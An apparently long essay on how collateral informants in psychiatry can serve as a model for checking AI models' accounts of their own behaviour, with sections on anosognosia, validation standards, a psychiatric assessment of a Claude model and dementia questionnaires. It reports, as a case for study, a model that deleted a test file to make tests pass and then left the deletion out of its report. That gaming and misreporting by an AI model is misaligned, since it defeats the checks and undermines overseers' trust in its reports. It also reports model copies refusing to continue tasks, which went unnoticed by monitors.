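# Collateral informants in psychiatry as a model for checking what AI systems say about their own behaviour

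## Impaired insight, collateral informants and AI self-reports

Some psychiatric and neurological illnesses impair the patient's ability to notice the illness. A person with schizophrenia may see no reason for treatment, and a person with dementia may say that their memory works well. Besides interviewing such patients, clinicians speak to relatives, read earlier records and rate the behaviour they observe. A collateral informant is anyone other than the patient who reports on the patient's behaviour, such as a relative or a case manager.

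People also ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, what they are like, what they have just done or what they would do in some situation. The answers are sometimes wrong. A relative or a hospital record can sometimes show that a patient's account is wrong or incomplete, and outside sources might do the same for a model's account of its own behaviour.

In *Un siècle après Babinski, faut-il toujours parler d'anosognosie ?*, Viader recounts that on 11 June 1914 the neurologist Joseph Babinski described to the Neurological Society of Paris two women who denied the paralysis of their left side. One of them seemed largely intact in intellect and feeling, yet she never complained of the paralysis or even mentioned it. When the examiner asked her to move her left arm, she stayed still and silent, "just as if the request concerned someone else", as translated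 in *Anosognosia and denial after right hemisphere stroke* (Azouvi and Peskine, 2012). Her own account left out the main fact about her health, but the examiner could reveal it with one request. Most psychiatric cases are harder because no single request settles them.

### Insight and anosognosia

Babinski (1914), in *Contribution to the study of the mental disorders in hemiplegia*, proposed the word anosognosia for this state, from the Greek for "without", "disease" and "knowledge". The term now covers patients' unawareness of any impairment that brain disease or injury has caused them, including blindness, language disorders and memory loss. Gainotti (2026), in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, notes that a patient with several disabilities may be unaware of one and fully aware of the others. One of Babinski's first patients complained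 of an old inflammation of the veins while unaware of being half paralysed. Anosognosia also varies in severity. In the most severe form Gainotti describes, patients cannot understand that they have the disability. In a milder form they recognise it once they run into a problem it causes, and in the mildest they can foresee some difficulties and prepare for them. The accuracy of a patient's answer about one ability is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the next, and a clinician has to check each answer separately.

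Insight, the broader psychiatric term, here means a patient's awareness of having an illness or impairment and of its effects. *Clinical Correlates of Poor Insight in Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder* acknowledges that psychiatrists have never agreed on one definition. Aubrey Lewis called insight the "correct attitude to a morbid change in oneself", a key early attempt at a definition according to the review *Instruments for assessing insight in psychosis*. In 1990 David split it into three components: recognising that one has a mental disorder, attributing one's symptoms to it, and accepting the need for treatment.

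Rose and Harvey, in *Anosognosia in schizophrenia* (2025), use "clinical insight" for roughly what David described. They distinguish it from neurocognitive insight, which is how well patients' understanding of their own mental abilities matches their measured performance, and from cognitive insight, which is how much people reflect on their beliefs and how certain they are of them. They cite estimates that between 50% and 98% of people with schizophrenia do not know that they have a mental illness. The range is probably so wide partly because the studies measured different things. Neurocognitive insight is the easiest of the three to apply to a machine, since it requires only a statement about performance and a measurement of that performance.

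### Three reasons for a false self-report

A patient who gives a false account may simply be unaware of the facts. Or the patient may have some knowledge of the impairment and fend it off because it is hard to bear, which is motivated denial. Or the patient may know perfectly well and withhold it from the questioner, which is concealment. (Ordinary forgetting also produces wrong answers, in patients and everyone else.)

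Babinski wrote of patients who were unaware of their paralysis "or seemed" to be, and, according to Viader, he asked whether the condition was feigned or real without firmly choosing. He also noticed that some of his patients had dreaded for years the paralysis they now ignored. Weinstein and Kahn later built on observations of this kind a theory that denial of illness is a form of social behaviour by which the patient adapts to the stress of disability. Viader objects that this theory cannot explain denial in the many patients who are fully alert and have no psychological history that would account for it.

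Clinicians have some ways of telling denial from unawareness. Prigatano, Russell and Meites (2024), in *Studying lack of awareness of cognitive decline in neurodegenerative diseases*, describe two people with mild cognitive impairment who both underreported their memory problems, though only one had classic anosognosia. Their scoring system, summarised in the editorial *To Know or Not to Know*, counts three signs of denial: anxiety, agitation or anger when the difficulties come up; an ability to recognise when one's behaviour affects other people; and active resistance, by counterargument or by avoiding the subject. *Disturbances in higher order consciousness encountered in neuropsychological rehabilitation and assessment* (Prigatano, 2024) adds the opposite, denial of ability.

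The categories are not clear-cut, though. Azouvi and Peskine describe patients who deny any weakness and yet never try to leave their chair on their own. They also cite a study by Marcel and colleagues in which some patients overestimated what they themselves could do, but not what the examiner could do in their condition. These patients evidently had some of the relevant knowledge, and changing the question brought it out.

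Relatives can help here too. Viader's article includes a study by Hainselin and colleagues of transient global amnesia, a sudden and temporary loss of memory. Of 36 patients tested during the episode, 31 reported no memory problem when asked directly. After the patients tried and failed to recall a story, 11 still reported no problem. Yet the patients were anxious and low in mood, and relatives had noticed signs of worry outside the hospital, so the hospital surroundings could not have caused them.

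Concealment depends more on circumstances. The American Psychiatric Association's *Practice Guidelines for the Psychiatric Evaluation of Adults, Third Edition*, warn that patients may minimise or deny difficulties, particularly if they did not seek help voluntarily. Aboraya, France and colleagues (2005), in *The Validity of Psychiatric Diagnosis Revisited*, give the example of a patient with paranoid delusions who fires a shotgun at a neighbour and then denies having any paranoid thoughts. Such a patient may believe the fear of the neighbour is entirely reasonable, or may foresee the consequences of an honest answer and avoid giving one. The denial would be worded the same way in both cases. The neighbour's testimony can establish that the patient's account is badly wrong, but not which explanation is right.

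### What clinicians add to the interview

The Association's guidelines recommend prior medical records, prescription databases and other treating clinicians as sources that can corroborate an interview or add new information. Relatives and friends can describe current symptoms, past treatment and what the patient was like before the illness, which a clinician meeting the patient for the first time cannot observe. Records usually predate the present question, so the current dispute has not influenced them.

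Observer ratings standardise these impressions by having a parent, teacher or carer score a standard list of behaviours, which allows comparison between patients and over time. When a patient and a relative fill in the same questionnaire, the difference between their answers, called the discrepancy score, is used to measure impaired awareness.

Direct evidence that collateral information improves psychiatric assessment is limited. On substance use, the American Psychiatric Association found four studies in which standardised questionnaires and collateral information identified more problems than clinical interviews or routine care did. All four were observational and had confounding factors. The use of collateral informants rests largely on expert consensus and the lack of a better alternative. In long-term psychotherapy, a call to the family can damage the patient's trust, and patients can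 refuse permission. *The Role of Decision-Making Capacity in Gathering Collateral Information* proposes that when illness may be causing the refusal, the psychiatrist should formally assess the patient's capacity to decide and then seek a second physician's agreement.

### The LEAD standard

Aboraya and colleagues use diabetes to illustrate psychiatry's lack of diagnostic laboratory tests. A physician who suspects diabetes from thirst and weight loss can order a glucose test, and the result does not depend on what the patient says. Researchers spent decades looking for an equivalent in mental illness, trying an enzyme in blood platelets, the body's hormonal response to the drug dexamethasone, and breakdown products of brain chemicals in spinal fluid. None became an unequivocal marker of a mental disorder. Twenty years after that review, *The LEADING guideline* (Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues,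 2025) still describes reliable biological markers as lacking for most mental health problems.

Researchers therefore had no test result to compare with the diagnoses from a new interview. In 1983 the American psychiatrist Robert Spitzer proposed a substitute, which he wanted for validating the Diagnostic Interview Schedule. He called it LEAD, for longitudinal, expert, all data. Expert clinicians make the diagnosis from evidence gathered over time, and they may use every available source, including relatives, hospital records and tests. Leckman and colleagues had introduced the expert and all-data elements a year earlier as the "best-estimate diagnosis", and Spitzer added the longitudinal one.

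Eijsbroek and colleagues describe a typical use in the preprint of their guideline. To validate the K-SADS-PL, a diagnostic interview for children and adolescents, researchers had five experienced child psychiatrists make diagnoses after at least three months of follow-up. The psychiatrists had access to medical records, questionnaires, laboratory tests and information from clinical staff, caregivers and teachers. The researchers withheld only the K-SADS-PL diagnoses, because the psychiatrists might otherwise have relied on the results they were supposed to check.

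LEAD is laborious and does not guarantee a correct result. Aboraya and colleagues say it is little used because it requires several experts to judge independently, discuss their disagreements and reach consensus. Published studies also tend to describe the procedure badly. Eijsbroek and colleagues examined 30 studies, which on average failed to meet 33% of the team's reporting standards. Most did not report how the experts had combined the data or how well they had agreed.

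A further weakness, which better reporting would not fix, is that sources can overlap. In a Swedish study, *Diagnostic validity of the MINI-KID disorder classifications*, two senior clinicians independently read six months of each patient's medical record, then conferred and reached consensus in every case. Their agreement is reassuring about how they read the record, but anything missing from the record was missing for both. In *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, where LEAD served as the reference for computer-based assessments of people's written answers, the therapists worked from reports that drew largely on what the participants had supplied about themselves. "All data" can therefore include a great deal of self-report, collected several times. How to weigh sources that overlap in this way is a separate problem.

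### Four kinds of AI self-report

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions as an assistant. Many models can also take actions such as running programs or editing files. Neither stage of training ensures that a model's descriptions of itself match its behaviour. A fluent self-description may come from the training text, or from the developer's efforts to give the assistant a certain character. These self-reports fall into four kinds, which differ a good deal in how far an outsider can check them.

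Predictions of behaviour are the easiest self-reports to check. If a model predicts that it would refuse a request, researchers can make the request a few hundred times and count the refusals. Few clinicians can do anything similar with a patient. The check is reliable only to the extent that the test resembles the situation the prediction is about.

A model that has finished a programming task may report that it ran the tests and that they all passed. The transcript, the stored record of the model's messages, actions and visible reasoning during the task, will normally show whether it ran them. It is less useful for checking the reason a model gives for an action, because a reason is partly a claim about what happened inside the system.

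To check a trait description such as "I am cautious", someone first has to decide which behaviours count as caution and collect enough conversations to see a pattern. Human raters or a language model can then score the conversations. Two careful raters may still disagree because they understand the word "cautious" differently.

Reports of internal states are the hardest to check, though some are easier than others. Researchers can compare a model's stated confidence with how often it is right, and they can at least partly check its description of how it did a sum against measurements of activity inside the network. There is no accepted test for a statement that it is content or distressed. Psychiatrists face a similar limit with collateral informants, since a daughter who can see whether her father pays his bills still cannot see his hallucinations.

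"Unaware" and "concealing" may not be the right words for a language model. A workable test is to look for the accurate information elsewhere, for example in the model's visible reasoning or in its answer to a differently worded question. If the information is there, lack of the information alone cannot explain the false report. If it is not found, the model may still have it, since a search can fail for many reasons.

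### Five conditions for a useful informant

Clinical practice suggests five conditions that an outside source should meet before anyone prefers it to the subject's own account. These conditions apply to human informants and, with some adjustment, to records and software.

1. The informant has seen the behaviour. A husband who lives with the patient can report on her nights, and a son who telephones on Sundays cannot. A judge that reads only a model's closing summary is in the son's position.

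2. The informant's errors are independent of the subject's. Suppose patient and informant each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong one time in a hundred. If the informant merely repeats what the patient said, both will be wrong one time in ten, and their agreement is worth nothing. Two language models that learned from similar text may fall anywhere between these extremes.

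3. The investigator knows the informant's own stake in the answer. An exhausted carer may overstate the patient's difficulties, while a relative who depends on the patient to drive may understate them. A company that assesses its own product has a stake as well. Knowing the stake does not remove the bias, but it suggests which way to correct for it.

4. An outside criterion exists, that is, evidence independent of both the self-report and the informant, such as a performance test. Without one, a disagreement shows that somebody is wrong and leaves open who.

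5. The record concerns the same subject over time. With patients this hardly needs saying. With AI systems it does, because a developer can replace a model while keeping the product's name, and the same model can behave quite differently under different instructions. Observations of last year's version are closer to a family history than to the patient's own file.

All five are hard to meet at once. The person who has seen most of a patient's behaviour is often the spouse, who also has the most to gain or lose from the diagnosis and hears the patient's version of events every day. A model's developer is in much the same position, since it has the fullest records and the largest stake.

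## The psychiatric assessment of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released the system card for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is the document in which a developer describes what a model can do and how the developer tested it. About two of this card's 245 pages describe an outside psychiatrist's assessment of the model. The psychiatrist Fukui (2026), who replied to those pages in *Whose Psychiatry Was Summoned?*, believes that no major developer had put such an assessment in a system card before.

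The assessment belongs to a chapter on model welfare, which covers whether a model has experiences or interests that matter for its own sake. Anthropic is deeply uncertain about this. It also has a practical reason to study a model's psychology, since something that works like distress might cause a model to behave badly. The company drew on the model's self-reports, its behaviour and measurements of activity inside the network. The psychiatrist and Eleos AI Research, a research organisation, made separate assessments.

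### Twenty hours of interviews

The psychiatrist, whom Anthropic does not name, took a psychodynamic approach. In psychodynamic therapy, the patient says whatever comes to mind, however rude or nonsensical, and the therapist looks for unconscious patterns and conflicts in it. The sessions lasted half an hour each and took place three or four times a week, for about 20 hours in total. The psychiatrist spoke to an early snapshot of the model, saved partway through its development.

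The sessions were grouped into blocks of four to six hours, so there were at most five blocks. Each block took place in a single context window, the text that a model can take into account as it writes. The model could refer back to earlier sessions within a block, but nothing carried over to the next block.

The findings were mostly favourable. The psychiatrist described a "relatively healthy neurotic organization", roughly a personality that worries too much and watches itself closely but keeps a firm grip on reality. The model's main concerns were aloneness and the discontinuity of its existence, uncertainty about its identity, and a compulsion to perform and earn its worth. It was closely attuned to the therapist's every word. The psychiatrist saw no psychosis or severe personality disturbance. Anthropic adds that using psychodynamic concepts to interpret the conversations does not show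 that the same processes occur in a model as in a person.

The model's regulation of emotion improved as the sessions progressed, but the design makes this finding hard to interpret. Within a block, the growing text of the conversation could have produced the improvement. Only the psychiatrist remembered earlier blocks, so an improvement between blocks would more likely reflect a change in how the psychiatrist asked the questions. Anthropic does not say whether the improvement occurred within blocks or between them.

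Two of the predictions at the end of the assessment concern how far to trust the model's self-reports. One is that Claude will probably evaluate its own behaviour and reasoning accurately even when it faces internal conflict. The other is that it has distress, rooted in fear of failure, which it will probably suppress to perform. Both could be true, since people can judge their own work well and still hide how they feel about it. But conversations with the model are weak evidence for either prediction.

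### The test for defences

In the psychodynamic tradition, a defence is a mental habit that keeps a painful thought or feeling at a distance. The psychiatrist wrote a test with 400 emotionally charged prompts, each meant to provoke one of eight defences, such as denial, projection or rationalisation, and 75 control prompts that involved no conflict. The model answered each prompt once, with no further conversation. Another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers using a clinical coding guide.

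The judge coded 2% of Mythos Preview's responses as defensive, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 4, 11% for Opus 4.1, and 4% for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If these are percentages of the 400 charged prompts, that is about 60 responses for Opus 4, 16 for Opus 4.6 and eight for Mythos Preview. Chance could explain the drop from 16 to eight, but it is very unlikely to explain the whole decline.

The choice of judge is a weakness. If Sonnet 4.6 tends to overlook some evasion common to Claude models, it will overlook it in all five, and Anthropic describes no comparison with human coders. The test also left out compliance, which the psychiatrist named after the interviews as one of the model's two main defences. The other, intellectualisation (thinking at length in place of feeling), was among the eight defences the test covered, and the judge found it more often than any other.

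### Fukui's reply

Hiroki Fukui is a forensic psychiatrist who has practised for more than 25 years and has no ties to Anthropic. He says his paper is an observation, not a criticism. Part of it concerns the assessment's choice of a single psychiatric tradition. A psychodynamic clinician may read the model's close attention to the therapist's words as vigilance caused by a fear of being misjudged, while a cognitive-behavioural clinician would see a bias towards signs of approval. Neither reading is wrong, but they lead to different follow-up questions.

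Fukui's more serious argument is that the assessment rested on uncorroborated self-report. Psychodynamic clinicians rely heavily on what patients say, but they check it against a developmental history, informants, observation in different settings and follow-up. He finds that none of these sources was available for Claude. He writes that such an assessment is untenable in forensic training, however articulate the self-report. The psychiatrist may therefore have described only the text that a language model produces when someone interviews it as a patient.

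Fukui also knows from his work with offenders that performance can be a defence. A prisoner who hopes for release may play the reformed offender so well that the interview never reaches anything uncomfortable. A model that complies compulsively and adapts to the therapist's every word might do something similar. A low score on eight other defences would not rule this out.

He also doubts the trend in the scores, because a model trained against a measure may learn to give answers that the measure does not count as defensive without becoming less defensive. Training on the test itself cannot explain the fall from 15% to 4% among the Opus models, since the psychiatrist developed the test for this assessment, and by then Anthropic had presumably finished training them. A weaker version of the objection is more plausible: training a model to sound secure and open could lower its defence score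 without anyone having the test in mind. The largest single drop, from 11% to 4%, came with Opus 4.5. This was the first model for which Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the character it wants Claude to have, was a large part of training, and the company improved the rest of its character training at the same time.

Fukui also cites his own experiments, in which language models interacted in groups. The models he instructed to treat the others as individuals became the main source of the group's dysfunction. This result is a reason for caution about well-meant interventions, but it is only distantly related to how one model answers a psychiatrist.

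### Stated preferences and actual choices

Fukui could find a gap between self-report and behaviour in the system card itself. Eleos conducted 259 interviews with two intermediate snapshots of Mythos Preview and also ran automated tests. The model's stated task preferences were largely consistent, but among harmless tasks they only weakly predicted its choices. It tended to report a preference for creative and complex tasks but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones. A daughter might notice a similar gap in a father who tells the doctor he enjoys reading but has not opened a book since the spring.

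Another of Eleos's checks supported a self-report that an interviewer might have dismissed as a pose. One snapshot of the model had said unprompted that it disliked writing "corporate positivity-speak". Eleos found that the model would write it without protest when instructed, but declined many such tasks when told that the user did not care whether they got done. It did not do this with other mundane tasks.

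Anthropic's own choice experiment complicates the first result. The company gave the model pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600 and asked it to complete the one it preferred. The model favoured difficult tasks more strongly than any earlier model tested, which is hard to reconcile with Eleos's finding that it did not choose complex tasks over simple ones. The two experiments used different snapshots of the model and different tasks, and Anthropic's set included harmful requests, which could account for some of the disagreement. Until someone runs both experiments on the same version, it is unclear which set of choices should count as the outside criterion for the model's stated preferences.

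### Evidence that the psychiatrist could have used

Fukui is right about the consultation Anthropic describes, but he goes too far if he means that a language model can have no history, informants or follow-up. Much of what he lists appears in the same system card, a few pages before the psychiatrist's findings.

Training records can stand in for part of a developmental history. Anthropic had noticed that Mythos Preview hedged excessively about its own experience, with phrases such as "I genuinely don't know what I am". The company traced this using influence functions, which estimate which training documents most affected a given output, and often found material written to shape Claude's character, including some about uncertainty over consciousness. A psychiatrist who has recorded "uncertainty about its identity" as a core concern would want to know this. It makes it plausible that the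 model is reciting its training material, but does not prove that the concern is empty, since people also learn their worries from somewhere.

Several users inside Anthropic also acted as informants. They reported that copies of the model had given up on a task, said it was too difficult and refused to continue even after some back and forth. The company's automated monitors, which rated the emotional tone of the model's work, had not detected these episodes. Anthropic heard about them often enough to suspect that they were not isolated incidents. A relative plays a similar role in a clinic by reporting behaviour from ordinary life that the standard instruments did not pick up.

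Transcripts can help check the prediction that Claude will evaluate its own behaviour accurately. In one case from training, Anthropic told the model to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, and the model deleted the file containing that test, arguing in its visible reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then truthfully reported that all five tests passed, but did not mention the deletion. Its reasoning had discussed the deletion, so missing information cannot explain the omission. One case from training does not refute a prediction about the model's general tendencies, but an assessor who had read it would probably have worded the prediction more cautiously.

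The prediction of suppressed distress is harder to check. Anthropic measured internal representations of emotion concepts while the model answered 450 questions about its circumstances, and an LLM judge rated the emotion in the answers. The two measures agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.46. In most of the answers where the internal measure was strongly negative but the judge's rating showed little distress, the model described an emotion without expressing it. This mismatch might reflect suppression, but it might equally reflect the subject matter, because the internal measure responds to emotion concepts attached to any character in the text. Anthropic does not treat the internal measure as evidence of experience.

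Anthropic does not mention giving the psychiatrist a case file. In three other interviews, it gave the model internal documents about its development and a draft of the welfare report, so the model apparently saw more background material than the psychiatrist did. Giving the psychiatrist such a file would have brought the assessment closer to the "all data" part of the LEAD standard, but the evidence would still not have been independent. Anthropic produced nearly all of it, would have chosen what to include, and has an interest in a calm, healthy model. The sources also overlap, because Mythos Preview was one of the two models that conducted and scored the conversations in the automated audits of its own apparent wellbeing.

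### Which patient the informant has met

The psychiatrist and an informant may not have met the same subject. The breaks between context windows are the lesser difficulty, and they help in testing consistency, because a model in a fresh window can't repeat remembered answers to seem consistent, as a patient might. Anthropic had another Claude model interview Mythos Preview about 50 times on each of 17 aspects of its situation, and an LLM judge rated Mythos Preview's final positions as highly consistent. This is fair evidence of a stable disposition but weak evidence of accuracy, since the same network gave all the answers and could repeat a falsehood instilled in training every time.

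Differences between snapshots matter more, because further training can change a model's behaviour. The psychiatrist assessed an early snapshot and Eleos two intermediate ones, while the users who complained of abandoned tasks were working with copies deployed inside the company. An informant who knows the deployed version may therefore contradict the psychiatrist without either being mistaken. The assessment applies even less to later models. Anthropic's system card for the later Mythos 5 places that model between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests, but similar scores would not justify applying a personality assessment of Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.

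What counts as the same patient therefore depends on the question. If the question is whether the model told the truth about a particular task, the patient is that one conversation, and the transcript is the best evidence. For a disposition, such as the "stable personality" that the psychiatrist inferred, the patient is a fixed snapshot of the model under known instructions. The informant then needs to have seen many conversations with that snapshot, and five context windows are few.

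### Outsiders with access

An outsider with a developer's access would see more than users do and have less at stake than the developer's staff. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the purpose is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. It also says that, to be independent, evaluators should hold no equity in the company.

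Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the same article, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face warns that an evaluator who tests only a model may miss the effect of the software around it. Staff who watch the system in daily use are better placed to notice that effect. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, in November. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they get less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

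An informant also has to be free to explain what they saw. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns the speed of the company's research and not its models' self-reports, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material.

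A similar report on self-reports might be able to publish some evidence more freely, since a transcript in which a model misdescribes its work need not help a competitor. Training records, the nearest thing to the patient's early history, might still be withheld, because Anthropic names training information as an example of what it regards as commercially sensitive. Readers might then learn that METR thought a model's account of itself was a product of training without being able to see why, whereas a clinician who doubts a daughter's story can ask her what she saw.

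A committee of the British House of Commons met this difficulty when it asked for the unredacted report on research speed. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, 4 December, in a letter of the same title, and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. Confidential access would also suit a psychiatric assessment of a model, because a second clinician could examine the informant's evidence without it being published.

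## Dementia: comparing the patient's account with a relative's

In memory clinics, informants give much of their evidence in questionnaires, which a second clinician can examine. Researchers have also followed some patients for years to see who developed dementia, so they can check both the patients' and the informants' answers against the outcomes.

Most of the follow-up studies concern people with mild cognitive impairment, a decline beyond normal ageing that shows up on tests but largely doesn't interfere with daily life. Some of these people stay stable or recover, and others develop dementia, often from Alzheimer's disease.

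### Parallel questionnaires

The Everyday Cognition scale (ECog) has 39 questions about memory, language, spatial ability and executive functions such as planning. The patient and the informant answer separately, comparing the patient now with ten years ago. One question is about remembering a few shopping items without a list. According to *Evaluating the Accuracy of Web-Based and In-Clinic Subjective Cognitive Decline Assessments*, 1 means no change or an improvement, 2 a doubtful or occasional decline, 3 a small but consistent decline, and 4 a large and consistent decline. Each person's score is the average of their answers.

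The discrepancy score, D, is the informant's rating minus the patient's own. Suppose a daughter's answers about her father average 2.8 and his own average 1.4:

D = 2.8 − 1.4 = 1.4

The daughter reports that her father has declined a little in most respects, while he reports hardly any change. A D of zero would mean that they agree on average, and a negative D would mean that he reports more decline than she does.

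Cacciamani, Godefroy and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Patterns of Domain-Specific Cognitive Complaints and Awareness Across the Alzheimer’s Disease*, analysed ECog answers from 591 people in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running study of brain scans and other markers of the disease. Among those with Alzheimer's dementia, the informants' ratings averaged about 2.8 and the patients' about 1.9. The daughter's rating is therefore typical for the relative of someone with dementia, and the gap between her and her father is somewhat wider than usual. The average ratings for memory alone were as follows (amyloid is a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease):

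| Group | Patient's rating | Informant's rating | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cognition, no amyloid | 1.60 | 1.32 | −0.3 |
| Normal cognition, amyloid | 1.71 | 1.33 | −0.4 |
| Mild cognitive impairment, amyloid | 2.38 | 2.27 | −0.1 |
| Alzheimer's dementia, amyloid | 2.34 | 3.28 | 0.9 |

The patients with dementia scored far lower on memory tests than the patients with mild impairment, but rated their memory no worse. Their informants' ratings were a point higher. People with normal cognition reported slightly more decline than their informants did.

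Similarly, the Anosognosia Questionnaire-Dementia (AQ-D) has one version for the patient and one for the informant. Both have the same 30 questions about how often the patient has problems with thinking, everyday tasks and behaviour.

Only informants answer the Informant Questionnaire on Cognitive Decline in the Elderly (IQCODE), so it gives no D. The original 1989 version had 26 questions, and a later one has 16. Answers range from 1 (much improved) to 5 (much worse). According to *Informant questionnaire on cognitive decline in the elderly (IQCODE)*, the informant must have known the person for at least ten years, and the patient's education does not affect the result, unlike in some cognitive tests.

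Chingono, Creavin and colleagues (2025), in *Informant accuracy of IQCODE, AD8 and GPCOGi for diagnosis of dementia*, tested the short version with people over 70 at 21 general practices in south-west England. It identified 95% of those whom a specialist diagnosed with dementia, but it also flagged 62% of the others, more than half of whom had some lesser impairment. A score that doesn't suggest dementia is therefore more informative than one that does. The 95% may be slightly too high, because the specialist also used a questionnaire on daily activities that the informant had filled in.

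### Predicting dementia from the discrepancy

If D measures a real loss of awareness, and that loss is an early sign of Alzheimer's disease, then people with mild impairment and a high D should develop dementia more often. Moore, Lund and Russell (2026), in *Unawareness of deficits in mild cognitive impairment*, found 11 studies that measured awareness in people with mild impairment and then followed them. Six reported a statistically significant link between poor awareness and later dementia. Four found a trend that was not significant or that the researchers did not test, and one found no link.

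The reviewers could not pool the results because all 11 studies measured awareness differently. In the four studies that sorted patients into aware and unaware, the share classed as unaware ranged from under 5% to 58%. Informants seemed to help, since five of the seven studies that used them found a significant link, compared with one of the four without informants.

In the largest study to use a discrepancy score, *Anosognosia Is an Independent Predictor of Conversion From Mild Cognitive Impairment*, Gerretsen and colleagues (2017) analysed ECog answers from 499 ADNI participants and looked at who developed Alzheimer's disease within five years. Unawareness had an odds ratio of 2.74, where 1 would mean no association. Adjusting for other predictors reduced this to 1.64 (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 2.40), so other differences between the patients accounted for much of the association,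 but not all of it.

An odds ratio of 1.64 is too small to be much use to a clinician assessing one patient. At the cut-off Gerretsen and colleagues give for D, 93% of the people who later developed Alzheimer's disease scored on the unaware side, as did 85% of those who did not. The researchers suggest that good awareness could identify patients unlikely to progress. By these figures, a score on the aware side would roughly halve a patient's estimated odds of progressing, but only 15% of the people who stayed free of the disease had one.

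Two smaller studies in the review also support D, with qualifications. Tabert and colleagues (2002) followed 92 patients of an American memory clinic. Patients whose informants reported more trouble with everyday activities than the patients themselves did had 4.4 times the risk of Alzheimer's disease. A second, shorter questionnaire about similar activities gave a ratio of 2.6, but its confidence interval (0.9 to 7.2) included 1, meaning no effect. The intervals for the two questionnaires overlap so much that the choice between them may not have mattered. Spalletta and colleagues (2014), with only 36 patients, found that the discrepancy on memory questions predicted dementia, while the discrepancies on language and executive function did not reach significance.

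The null result came from Cova and colleagues (2017), who followed 282 patients. They asked patients whether they had more memory problems than most people, and classed those who said no as unaware. This is a poor test of awareness, because patients may know their memory is failing but believe their friends' memories are no better. Nobili and colleagues (2010) used a fuller questionnaire, again without informants. About 40% of their unaware patients progressed each year, compared with 22% of the aware ones, but with 40 patients the difference was not significant.

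Munro and colleagues (2018) found a significant predictor of dementia without using informants. They compared people's answers about forgetting with their scores on memory tests, and those who complained least relative to their scores were more likely to develop dementia. The study had only 33 participants and followed them for 19 months on average.

Some of these results may have little to do with awareness. Gifford and colleagues (2014) found a higher risk when only the informant complained than when nobody did, as one would expect if informants simply notice real decline. Chang and colleagues (2023) provide a better comparison. The risk was highest when patient and informant both reported problems (hazard ratio 5.14) and lower when only the informant did (2.32). D would often have been close to zero in the first group. Chang's results are mixed, though, since 83% of patients who reported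 no problems progressed to dementia, against 44% of those who reported many. The team did not test any of these differences for significance.

Before tests show any impairment, people may notice changes in their memory that their relatives cannot yet see. In *The Role of Dyads in Subjective Reporting and Prediction of Cognitive Worsening*, Pérez-Blanco, Nieto-Vieites and colleagues (2025) followed 175 people in north-western Spain who still performed normally on tests. Those who complained about their memory when their informants hardly did were more likely to decline than those whose informants agreed with them (hazard ratio 1.65). The study could not determine whether unaware people were at higher risk, because only two participants had an informant who complained when they did not.

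### Ratings compared with cognitive tests

Tests of memory and other abilities provide an outside criterion without a wait of several years. Cacciamani and colleagues (2022) report that in ADNI, informants' memory ratings correlated at −0.64 with memory test scores, and patients' own ratings at −0.38. (The correlations are negative because a high rating means more decline.) Informants' ratings also correlated more strongly than patients' with test scores for language, spatial ability and executive function, although for executive function the informants' correlation was only −0.29.

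Cacciamani and colleagues also tested how well memory ratings separated people with mild impairment from healthy controls. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, informants' ratings scored 0.86, patients' ratings 0.83 and D only 0.63. D was better at separating dementia from mild impairment, where patients' ratings were nearly useless, but the informant's rating alone was better still. This comparison favours the informants somewhat, because ADNI's diagnoses already considered memory complaints from patients and the people close to them.

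Krejčí, Matušková and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing self and informant perspectives on neuropsychiatric symptoms in older adults*, asked about changes in mood, motivation and behaviour. Their sample included 127 patients of a memory clinic in Prague, none of whom had dementia. Patients whose informants reported more symptoms tended to have worse memory, executive function and overall cognition. Patients' own ratings were almost unrelated to their test results, except that those who rated themselves as more apathetic did worse on tests of attention. Informants' apathy ratings were not linked to attention.

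This association was about as strong as the ones the team found for informants, so it would be a mistake to discard the patients' answers as noise. A patient may feel that he has to force himself to do things before his wife sees him leave anything undone. When Krejčí and colleagues entered the two ratings separately, the ratings explained on average 6% of the variation in test scores, while the difference between them explained 2%.

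### An exaggerating relative and an unaware patient

Some simple algebra shows why subtraction loses so much. Let T be the patient's true decline on the questionnaire's scale. The patient understates it by u and rates himself T − u. The informant exaggerates by b and gives a rating of T + b. Then

D = (T + b) − (T − u) = b + u

The true decline cancels out, so D contains only the two people's combined errors. This helps explain why D is worse than the informant's rating at finding people who are impaired.

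In the earlier example, D would be 1.4 for any of several true levels of decline. If the father's true decline is 2.8, the daughter is right and he is unaware of it. If it is 1.4, he is right and she exaggerates. If it is 2.1, each of them is wrong by 0.7. A relative who plays down the problem can also hide a patient's unawareness, because D is zero when both understate the decline by the same amount.

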